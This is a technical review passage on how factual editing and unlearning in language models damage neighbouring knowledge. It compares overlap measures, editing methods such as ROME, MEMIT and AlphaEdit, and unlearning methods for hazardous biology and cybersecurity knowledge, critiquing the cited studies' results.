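To choose in advance what to protect, a developer needs a measure of overlap that works in an ordinary pretrained model. Baser and colleagues tested one such measure, CLaRE, on factual edits. It uses only a prompt for each fact, such as "The capital of Denmark is". CLaRE runs the model on the prompt and records the residual stream at the last token of the subject, "Denmark", after the deepest layer that causal tracing links to recalling facts. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their recorded vectors, so a developer can compute it before making any edit.

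### Overlap and damage in three models

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one as a control. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that restrain the weight changes, PRUNE and RECT. They measured how much the model's output for each control fact changed, using both the shift in the answer's log-probability and the distance between the model's full lists of logits before and after the edit.

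The table gives the rank correlation between similarity and movement, which would be 1 if the more similar control fact always moved further. Each range covers the five editing methods. The table also includes GradSim, the cosine similarity between two facts' gradients, for comparison. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed GradSim in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* to predict how edits spread.

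| Model | Answer's log-probability: CLaRE | Answer's log-probability: GradSim | All logits: CLaRE | All logits: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

A second analysis in the same paper, using the same pairs and measure, gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for all logits in Llama 3. Baser and colleagues do not explain the difference, but even the lower figures are well above GradSim's.

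These results support prediction 1, that damage follows the overlap of internal representations. They also suggest that the finding depends little on which layer a researcher picks. The correlation at the chosen layer was within one percentage point of the best at any layer, and a layer one third of the way up the model gave a correlation almost as high.

The correlations would probably be lower for randomly chosen pairs. Baser and colleagues used a trial with AlphaEdit to select pairs with a wide range of effect sizes. Most pairs in the full collection have similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, where editing one fact barely affects the other, so a random sample would contain few large effects to rank. A rank correlation also doesn't show what share of the high-scoring facts an edit damages, which a tester would want to know.

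Prediction 1 also requires overlap to do better than topic labels, which the comparison did not include. High-scoring pairs often involve different subjects, as do 88% of the links in one GPT-J cluster of 1,149 facts. But each subject is a single entity, so different subjects can share a topic. The five most connected facts in GPT-J concern Kate Winslet, Audrey Hepburn and Mark Wahlberg, whom a simple label like "film actors" would also have grouped together.

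The correlation also does not establish a cause, as Baser and colleagues acknowledge. The same pattern appeared when they compared one edited fact with many control facts, so differences in the size of the edits cannot alone explain it. But some control facts might be fragile for other reasons, such as the correct answer being only slightly more probable than the next one. Wybitul and colleagues changed the separation between subjects and found less damage, which is better evidence of causation, but their models had only 254 million weights. Together, the two studies make a good case for prediction 1 in models of up to eight billion weights, which are small by current standards.

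#### A threshold at 0.7?

Damage was slight below a similarity of about 0.7 and rose steeply above it, whereas the overlap formula predicts a steady increase. Baser and colleagues suggest that 0.7 marks a boundary within which facts share circuits. A simpler possibility is that the vectors share a large component, as raw keys do. If that component makes up half of each vector's squared length, unrelated facts have a cosine of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.7 means that the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.4. Recomputing the similarity scores without the shared component would show whether the threshold is real.

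Editing one fact does not always damage facts that are highly similar to it. When an edit to GPT-2 XL changed Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital shifted by only 0.07, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. After an edit to Germany's language, the log-probability of Polish as the language of Poland shifted by 1.43. Baser and colleagues list this shift as minimal too, but it is a fourfold change in probability, so some of the cases they present as exceptions do show damage.

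### Why a gradient measure does worse

The theory uses the dot product of gradients to predict the effect of a small gradient step, so GradSim looks closer to it. However, ROME and its successors write a new value for the edited key instead of taking such a step. A control fact whose key has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key receives about 60% of the same addition, which may move many of its logits. Gradients reflect whether the two facts' answers depend on the same part of the value, which matters for the control fact's own answer but much less for the full list of logits. GradSim also includes the gradients of all the layers that the editor does not change.

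Two details of GradSim's definition may widen the gap. GradSim uses the gradient of the edited fact's old answer, although the edit promotes a new one. It also gives the lowest scores to facts whose gradients point in the opposite direction to the edited fact's, but these facts should change a lot, and Baser and colleagues counted changes in either direction. A fairer test would compute the gradients only for the edited matrices, use the new answer, and rank the facts by the absolute value of the dot product.

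Qin and colleagues originally designed GradSim to predict whether related facts take on the new answers that an edit implies. Using ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, they found correlations of up to 0.85 for these facts. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, which agrees with GradSim's weaker results in the later study. The 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim predicts changes in related facts. The data form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits, and a failed edit will seldom change related facts either.

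For Llama 3, CLaRE stores 16 kilobytes per fact, whereas a full gradient takes 32 gigabytes. A developer could therefore use CLaRE to screen thousands of facts for an unlearning retain set.

### Edits that miss what follows from them

A factual edit can alter facts it should leave alone, and it can also fail to change the facts it implies. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, checks for both failures. Four of its six tests cover facts that should change with an edit, and the other two cover facts that should stay the same. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also give Arabic as his language. Qin and colleagues report that editing methods of the time usually succeeded on more than 90% of direct edits but struggled to get half of the implied facts right.

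When gradient similarity conflicts with logic, the models' errors follow similarity. After the edit that changed DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two sentences have very similar gradients, although their correct completions differ. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language, and "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edit than "Arabic" did. In a Chinese-English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly perpendicular, and edits made in one language seldom worked in the other.

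*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for different kinds of implied fact. With MEMIT on Llama 3, 99.8% of direct edits succeeded. The model gave the new answer to 75.7% of questions that used another name for the subject, but it updated only 18.6% of the facts that followed from the edit by a logical rule. Another name for the subject probably produces a key similar to the edited one, while a logical consequence may have a quite different key.

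ChainEdit edits a fact's logical consequences along with the fact itself. It extracts rules from Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is the father's spouse, and uses the language model to pick out those that hold generally. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse and edits Alice's mother to match. This raised the score for logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%. The score for questions that need several steps of reasoning rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and the score for alternative names fell by ten points. Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the same relations that the benchmark uses, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of fact.

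Some of the low scores are due to the benchmark's design. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the question is which city that university is in. A model that is wrong about the university's location will fail even if it combines the facts correctly. Dong and colleagues therefore built versions of RippleEdits that use the model's own beliefs for the intermediate step or supply them in the prompt.

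*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured missed updates and unwanted changes in GPT-J after edits with five methods. On average, an edit updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but it also changed the model's answers from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Many of the facts in this second group concern the edited subject itself, so the damage rate is much higher than it would be for a random sample. AlphaEdit did the most damage, at 71.2%. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, did best on both measures, with 68.2% updated and 54.5% damaged, so better propagation need not mean more damage.

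Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how close their keys were to those of the related facts. The closer the keys were, the more the edits damaged facts that should have stayed the same, as prediction 1 implies. Implied facts were updated most often at moderate closeness, and could be updated less often when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. This qualifies prediction 5, that separated codes reduce an edit's spread to facts that should change, because overlap helps an edit spread only if the two facts need compatible changes.

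### Is the right reach defined?

All these scores require someone to know which facts should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody knows this. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian or both come from a third country, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among these possibilities. Similarly, an edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street does not determine the new address.

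It is hard to know which of a model's other beliefs should change after a factual edit, for several reasons. The implications of a new fact depend on what else the model believes, which evaluations of editing have not checked. Edits also come without context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so, and whether the tower has moved or the map was wrong. Many implications are also matters of degree. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but how much is unclear.

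Hase and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata facts. They also fitted a statistical model to the same data, which gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. Even in this artificial setting, where the correct effect of an edit was known exactly, the edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones.

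ChainEdit's rule format handles ambiguity by recording each possible outcome so that a user can pick one. For example, if an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could be the father of both, but these two outcomes cannot both be true. Recording the options is useful in practice, but the main point of the objection still holds, because the edit alone does not determine which outcome is correct.

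The objection has less force against measurements of collateral damage, because Stockholm remains the capital of Sweden on any reasonable view of what follows from moving the Space Needle. Scores for implied facts therefore deserve more caution than scores for unrelated facts. The objection also has less force against safety edits, which often come with a direct statement of their target, such as a list of questions to refuse, although people may still disagree about borderline topics such as ordinary virology.

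### Several facts about one subject

Editing a fact's consequences along with the fact itself creates a new difficulty, because these facts often share a subject. "The father of Alice is" and "The mother of Alice is" have similar keys, since MEMIT takes the key from the last token of the name. If the keys were identical, a least-squares fit to two different values would give their average. When Dong and colleagues used ChainEdit with MEMIT, the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. With MEMIT-Merge, a variant that computes one value for all the new facts about a subject, the rate was 98.2%. One value can serve several facts because later layers can use different parts of it for different questions.

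In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made the keys of unrelated edits overlap by taking them from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits, Llama 3 produced 26.3% of the new facts correctly, compared with 79.7% when the keys came from the subjects' names. Protecting the keys of earlier edits raised these figures to 54.7% and 96.8%. The facts and the model were the same in both conditions, so this is close to a direct test of overlap. But the last token may also be a worse place to store a fact, which would lower the success rate even without interference.

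### AlphaEdit and its guarantee

Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit in 2025 to rule out damage to existing knowledge by construction. As Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe it, the method has four steps:

1. It collects the keys K₀ that a layer produces for a sample of knowledge to preserve.
2. It decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction.
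3. It keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of practically zero, called the null space, and builds a matrix P that removes everything else from a key.
4. It finds a weight change of the form ΔP that gives the edited keys their new values. Penalties discourage large changes and changes to the outputs for earlier edits.

For every sampled key k₀, Pk₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀. An edit of any size therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged for the sampled keys and any linear combination of them.

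With the two keys used earlier, if k2 = (0.6, 0.8) is the preserved key, the null space is the single direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the edited key k1 = (1, 0) onto that direction gives (0.64, −0.48), which is exactly Kortge's novelty vector. AlphaEdit also has the same limit as his rule. If the third key, (0, 1), were preserved too, the null space would contain only the zero vector and AlphaEdit could change nothing.

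In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues point out that in large models K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. Each edit therefore slightly changes the outputs for the preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, these changes kept growing and often exceeded those caused by MEMIT, which is not designed to keep the outputs exactly the same.

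*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit's null space comes from a finite sample of keys. The guarantee may not cover a rare fact outside that sample, because the fact could depend on directions that AlphaEdit treats as free. Like the overlap formula, the guarantee also holds only for one matrix with fixed keys, whereas AlphaEdit normally edits several layers.

Suresh and Hariharan reran the original AlphaEdit code. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.3% of the edited facts and 93.4% of paraphrases, close to the published figures. But its accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. These facts are close in meaning to the edited ones, so their keys may well have a component in the directions that the edits use. AlphaEdit therefore protects ordinary text better than it protects the facts most at risk.

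AlphaEdit did not work on every model. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where the score for neighbouring facts fell by only four points. On Gemma-2-2B, the new answer scored higher than the old one for just 45% of edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalisation step after each MLP layer, which would rescale the value that the edit installs. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance on the same test, so that result shows little about AlphaEdit.

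### Thousands of edits

Prediction 4 is that damage accumulates when an editor calculates each edit without accounting for earlier ones. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of an editor on Llama 3 that differed only in whether the calculation included the keys of earlier edits. After 2,000 edits, the model edited with those keys produced 95.6% of the new facts and scored 59.8 on MMLU, while the model edited without them produced none and scored 10. Replacing the earlier keys with keys from randomly chosen facts slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but made the edits less successful. The benefit therefore depends on protecting the right keys, not merely on making smaller changes.

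However, the damage grew unevenly. When *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* tested MEMIT on Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100 edits, general ability and editing success held up in the early rounds, then collapsed almost completely after round 10. The loop in which larger weights lead to larger edits explains this sudden drop better than the sum of many small shifts, which would not produce it alone. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues edited a model with a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, and its weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy fell sharply. When all the edits were refitted jointly, the size of the weights in Qwen3-8B's most affected layer rose only from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

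AlphaEdit is designed to protect earlier edits, but two studies differed widely on how well its edits last. The table gives the share of successful CounterFact edits. Suresh and Hariharan made edits in batches of 100 and counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. The *BetaEdit* experiments made one edit at a time and required the new answer to be the most probable of all.

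| Study | Model | First check | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama 3 8B | 99.3% (2,000 edits) | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | GPT-J | 99.8% (2,000 edits) | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| *BetaEdit* | Llama 3 8B | 97.3% (300 edits) | 0% | 0% |
| *BetaEdit* | GPT-J | 98.9% (300 edits) | 95.9% | 82.6% |

A model that outputs nonsense would still pass the first test about half the time, so 49% after 5,000 edits means complete failure. Llama 3 had failed by then in both studies. GPT-J's apparent recovery from 48.3% to 97.8% is suspicious, though Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact. No such dip appears in the other study, and GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually, which both make a fault in the evaluation at 5,000 edits more likely.

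In the same experiment, Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Although none of the edits concerned refusals, the model also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound similar.

The results also depended on the content of the edits. A version of MEMIT that protected earlier edits failed completely on Llama 3 within 10,000 CounterFact edits, but 93.2% of edits still worked after 10,000 from ZsRE, a set of question-answer pairs. CounterFact edits contradict what the model learned in training, whereas the unedited model already scored about 37% on the ZsRE answers. This fits prediction 3, that damage grows with the size of the change, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

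Collapse is not inevitable. The *BetaEdit* method restores a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys and recalculates the null space every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. On Llama 3, it still produced 73.2% of the new facts after 10,000 CounterFact edits, and MMLU stood at 57.4. Removing either change led to total failure. Even the full method roughly halved the score for unrelated facts, from 21.8% to 10.2%. (Both figures are low because the right answer must be the most probable of all.)

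*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that three editing methods that normalise their updates, including RLEdit, largely preserve a model's general ability over long series of edits. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, however, which made one edit at a time rather than in the larger batches common elsewhere, RLEdit failed completely by 5,000 edits. A claim that a method survives 10,000 edits therefore means little without the batch size.

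In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose another reason for collapse. Hidden representations vary very little in some directions, so even a small change there is large compared with the usual signal. They found that this relative distortion rose as performance fell, with rank correlations of about −0.9 for ROME. But both quantities change as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated whatever caused the decline. For AlphaEdit, the correlation between distortion and locality was near zero. Later layers may also not use the distorted directions, which would make the distortion harmless.

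### When the model has to answer freely

Common tests of editing are easy. Some only check whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Others use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks the next token. Ren and colleagues instead let the models write their own answers and had a larger language model judge the meaning. Methods with nearly perfect published scores for single edits did much worse on this test. After a long series of ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on paraphrases. ROME's scores dropped to near zero as the edits accumulated.

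AlphaEdit also scored only 8.4% for locality and 8.6% on questions that require applying the new fact. The locality figure overstates the damage from editing. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, but an unedited reasoning model scored only 15.5% on the same test, so the score evidently depends on whether the answers are correct. Editing that model with AlphaEdit cut its score by about half, to 8.0%.

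Suresh and Hariharan found a similar gap between probabilities and written text. Their edited models passed the probability tests but often produced incoherent text. The released code had a fault in its text generator, and fixing the fault improved the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

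Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. They found that an edit could produce the right next token while the model's later reasoning returned to the outdated fact. AlphaEdit succeeded on 46% of the edited questions in this model, even though it barely affected mathematical ability after 100 edits. The old fact had remained somewhere the edit did not reach, perhaps in other layers or under other keys.

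A simpler method, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt without changing the weights, did far better. On the same model, it answered 90% of the edited questions correctly and left the locality score unchanged at 15.5%, but responses were slower. This method is often the better choice for correcting facts. It cannot remove hazardous knowledge, because anyone with a copy of the model can still extract that knowledge from the weights.

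## Measurements of language models after unlearning

Factual editors such as ROME change one association in one or a few layers, whereas unlearning trains a model on whole passages. Most of the words and grammar in a hazardous passage also occur in harmless text, so unlearning may cause both local collateral damage, which increases with a text's overlap with the forget set, and general damage, which affects nearly all text.

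### How damage fades with distance

To measure how far damage spreads, Su and colleagues grouped Wikipedia passages into ten domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own predictions after adjusting the logits. After gradient ascent on Llama, they also tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table gives the average results for gradient ascent on Llama.

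| Passages tested | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz accuracy before | Points lost in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.2 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.8 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.4 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

Average damage decreased with distance for every method on both models but did not reach zero, which matches prediction 2. The methods differed far more in strength than in this pattern. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity there by only 5% to 65%. The weaker methods did less damage partly because they removed less knowledge. Even gradient ascent left much of the knowledge in place, since Llama answered 52.1% of the questions about the forget set afterward.

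Quiz scores fell almost as much in other domains as in the same domain. If we take the 2.9 points lost in other domains as the general component, it accounts for 81% of the loss in the same domain and 31% of the loss on the forget set. When perplexity is compared on a logarithmic scale, the general share of same-domain damage is 66%. These shares are uncertain, because the 0.7-point gap between same-domain and other-domain losses could arise by chance unless the quiz had many thousands of questions. But a large general component is plausible for this method, because gradient ascent also acts on the ordinary words in the forget set, and nothing in this training penalised damage to other text.

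Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the same decline for hazardous biology in *RippleBench*. They extracted 584 topics from the biosecurity questions in WMDP, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five questions per article. They used the resulting 352,961 questions to test versions of Llama 3 8B edited with eight unlearning methods. Accuracy generally dropped most near the target and recovered with distance, but all eight methods caused appreciable losses even on distant topics. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM (erasure of language memory), while the loss was large at every distance with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set.

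The distance scale is rough because it comes from a separate embedding model. The nearest neighbours of "Agent Orange", for example, include an album of that name and the blood orange. Errors like these would mix near and far topics and make the decline look more gradual than it is.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. ELM's curve was nearly identical on four models, and RMU's on two. Overlap within the model could still matter, because models trained on similar English text may represent biology in similar ways, and the same method would then damage the same neighbours in each.

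They also found that performance fell much less on differently worded questions about the same topics than on the WMDP questions themselves. They take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings instead of concepts. That can't be the whole explanation for RMU, which trains on scientific papers, not the test questions. An encyclopedia question about anthrax may have less in common with those papers than a specialist's question does. Some of the gap is also desirable, since most encyclopedia facts about anthrax are harmless. A low WMDP score therefore does not show that a model has lost its knowledge of a subject.

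### Failures that exam averages miss

Ko and colleagues call unintended losses of harmless knowledge "knowledge holes". They searched Zephyr-7B after RMU for holes both near the hazardous biology and in areas nobody would think to test. They used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write valid questions that the edited model answers badly, then discarded any that the forget set would help answer.

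For the RMU-edited model, this search produced 75 varied questions. The original model answered them well, but 98.7% of the edited model's replies got the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues did the same for three methods that had removed 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons from another model. Between 82% and 89% of replies got the lowest grade, while MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points. The search found failures in the edited models, but it kept only questions that had already caused them, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

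An edited model can also fail a harmless question because of the text that precedes it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The unedited Zephyr-7B got 55.9% right, close to its ordinary MMLU score of 58.1%. After RMU, its ordinary score was still 56.5%, but its score with a WMDP question in front fell to 29.5%, not far above guessing. In one example, the edited model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it replied with gibberish when the same question followed a preface about a biosecurity review.

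A question about plant pigments has little to do with weapons, so the overlap formula would predict almost no damage to it when it is asked alone. But RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, and attention can carry those activations forward to a question that follows. An item's overlap with the target therefore depends on its context, which was not the case in early connectionist networks. A test that presents each question by itself cannot detect damage that appears only after hazardous text.

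### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Ko and colleagues conclude that developers need to know which harmless knowledge is at risk before they start unlearning. Su and colleagues tested whether this risk can be predicted. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they predicted the damage to performance on the evaluation set relative to the amount of forgetting achieved. They used 80 features computed from the texts and a small embedding model, without gradients or edited models.

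They fitted three kinds of regression and tested them on domains not used in the fitting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage explained, for whichever regression did best. The first column of results comes from leaving out each of nine domains in turn, and the second from a tenth domain held out throughout.

| Model | Method | Nine domains in turn | Tenth domain |
|---|---|---|---|
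| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Choosing the best of three regressions after the fact makes these figures somewhat too favourable. For gradient ascent on Qwen, R² on the tenth domain ranged from 0.26 to 0.75 depending on the regression. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the regressions rank the risks. It reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, but 0.59 on Llama in another comparison using the same test. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide what to check first, but not as a substitute for checking.

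The most informative features compared the forget set with the evaluation set. The strongest was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. Damage was smaller when these averages were further apart. On Llama, features based only on the averages gave rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.35 for NPO, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for all the features. For UNDIAL, adding the other features made no difference.

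Unlearning also did more damage outside the forget set when the passages in the set closely resembled each other. This fits the mathematics of repeated edits, in which shifts from similar items add up while shifts from dissimilar ones partly cancel.

These results support prediction 1, that damage follows overlap, but only indirectly, because the embeddings measure how similar the texts are, which may not match how similar the edited model's representations are. The evidence about models' internal representations comes from factual edits and from Wybitul and colleagues, who reduced the damage from gradient ascent by separating biology from other subjects during training.

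### Choosing what to retain

Connectionist research suggests using such forecasts to choose what to rehearse during unlearning. Saxena and colleagues found that rehearsal works best when it focuses on the old items most similar to the new one, and Dolgova and Stich found that unlearning in image classifiers does the most harm to the examples most similar to the forget set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They removed facts about well-known people, such as the writer Stephen King, using reinforcement learning that penalises words conveying those facts and rewards refusals. Their retain set covers other knowledge that the model should still provide.

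They call their way of choosing retained examples adaptive neighbourhood sampling. It has three steps:

1. Before the reinforcement learning starts, the program records the model's internal representation of every example. It ranks the retained examples by their distance from the forget set.
2. It gives extra weight to the n closest examples, according to the formula weight = 1 + β × (1 − rank/n). All other examples get a weight of 1.
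3. During training, it draws retained examples at random in proportion to their weights.

In one setting, n was 10% of the retain set and β was 3. With 1,000 retained examples, the closest would have a weight of almost 4, the fiftieth 2.5, and the hundredth and everything after it 1. The closest hundred would make up about 22% of the draws instead of 10%.

The table compares uniform and weighted sampling on Llama 3 8B under two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure how much of the correct wording appears in the model's answers, so they should be low for facts the model is meant to forget and high for neighbouring facts.

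| Version | Forgotten facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, weighted sampling | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, weighted sampling | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Weighted sampling barely affected forgetting and raised the score on neighbouring knowledge by about six points, roughly a quarter of what unlearning had taken away. The table has no margins of error, and the PPO version achieved its gain with a smaller change in sampling than the GRPO version, so the size of the benefit needs confirmation. Much of the neighbouring knowledge was still missing even with weighting, yet the MMLU score stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's 63.3.

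Xu and colleagues measured closeness with Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the forget set varies a lot. They preferred it to cosine and Euclidean distance because it best separated forget examples from retained ones. They did not compare how well the three measures predict which retained examples unlearning harms, which would have been a better basis for the choice.

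In the tracked part of the data, the distances changed by an average of only 1.1% during training, and their ranking at the end was almost the same as at the start. The original ranking remained valid in this case, although a large edit can alter the representations from which a developer calculated overlap.

The results agree with the classical advice to rehearse near neighbours, but in unlearning, rehearsing a close neighbour can also rehearse part of the target. Saxena and colleagues had no such conflict when they taught a network to recognise boots while rehearsing sneakers. In unlearning, Xu and colleagues found that too much weight on near examples weakened forgetting. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a similar conflict in an image classifier. Its method protects only distant classes in the first stage of training. When that stage also protected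 adjacent classes, the share of test images that the network should have forgotten but still recognised rose to 5.0%.

Some of the damage from unlearning is general, so a retain set of only near neighbours is not enough. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that relying on any single set of neighbours is a poor choice, and that a varied retain set better balances forgetting and usefulness. Adaptive neighbourhood sampling accounts for the general damage by keeping distant examples but giving them less weight.

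Adding known failures to the retain set has limited benefit. Ko and colleagues added 600 questions from their search, along with 100 questions on adjacent subjects, and repeated the unlearning. The average grade on the 600 questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 out of 10. A new search found different failures, and so did the searches after two more rounds.

They compare this to peeling an onion, but the experiment's design may have contributed to it. To keep the retain set at 817 questions, they removed 700 of its general questions, which left other knowledge less protected. A search for failures will also tend to find some as long as any remain, so finding new ones does not show that the total stayed the same. According to Prediction 6, rehearsal also protects unrehearsed items that resemble the rehearsed ones. Testing that here would require counting failures on a fixed set of similar questions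 before and after each round.

### Keeping shared directions out of the edit

Retain sets counteract the damage that forgetting steps cause, while several newer methods try to prevent it by limiting which directions an update can use. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give the example of making "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could forget the fact itself, but it could also forget what "capital" means or that "is" needs an answer after it. Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates that different facts would produce, and found a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the updates for this fact and for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". To a first approximation, forgetting Paris would therefore make the model forget Madrid 84% as strongly.

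Interference at a weight matrix depends on the overlap between incoming activations and the overlap between gradients, and CIR reduces both. It finds the average activation across the forget texts and the 24 directions in which activations vary most, then subtracts these components before calculating the update. It does the same for the gradients, with 36 directions. What remains is more specific to the fact being unlearned. This is close to Kortge's novelty rule, which used only the unfamiliar part of each input.

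Sondej and Yang used their method, CIR, to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, and report 30 times less disruption than with competing methods. That number mostly reflects their stopping rules. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% and the other methods when it had risen by 3%. Comparing the methods at the same rise is more informative. When the others also had to stop at 0.1%, none reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point, so CIR removed more hazardous knowledge for the same damage to ordinary text. But Wikipedia covers so many subjects that an average over it would hardly reveal damage confined to virology.

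*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a method that protects neighbouring science more directly. The method collects activations from harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one on the same subject. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the activations' strength and keeps every weight change perpendicular to them. AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge in the same way, but uses a general sample of text. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions, which seemed to leave ample room for unlearning.

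After unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, and still complied with every harmless one. But its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it had become more inclined to refuse without losing much knowledge. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on those questions fell substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In every setting where accuracy on hazardous questions dropped a lot, general ability dropped too.

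The restriction to unprotected directions probably doesn't explain why Qwen lost so little knowledge, because the same training without the restriction lowered accuracy on hazardous questions only to 47.3%. Ronchetti edited one kind of attention matrix in the last quarter of the layers, and the knowledge may be stored mainly elsewhere. The fall in Granite's general ability is consistent with the method protecting only the sampled items and combinations of them, a limit it shares with retain sets and AlphaEdit. The measure of success on harmless questions is weak because it counts whether the model complied, not whether it answered correctly.

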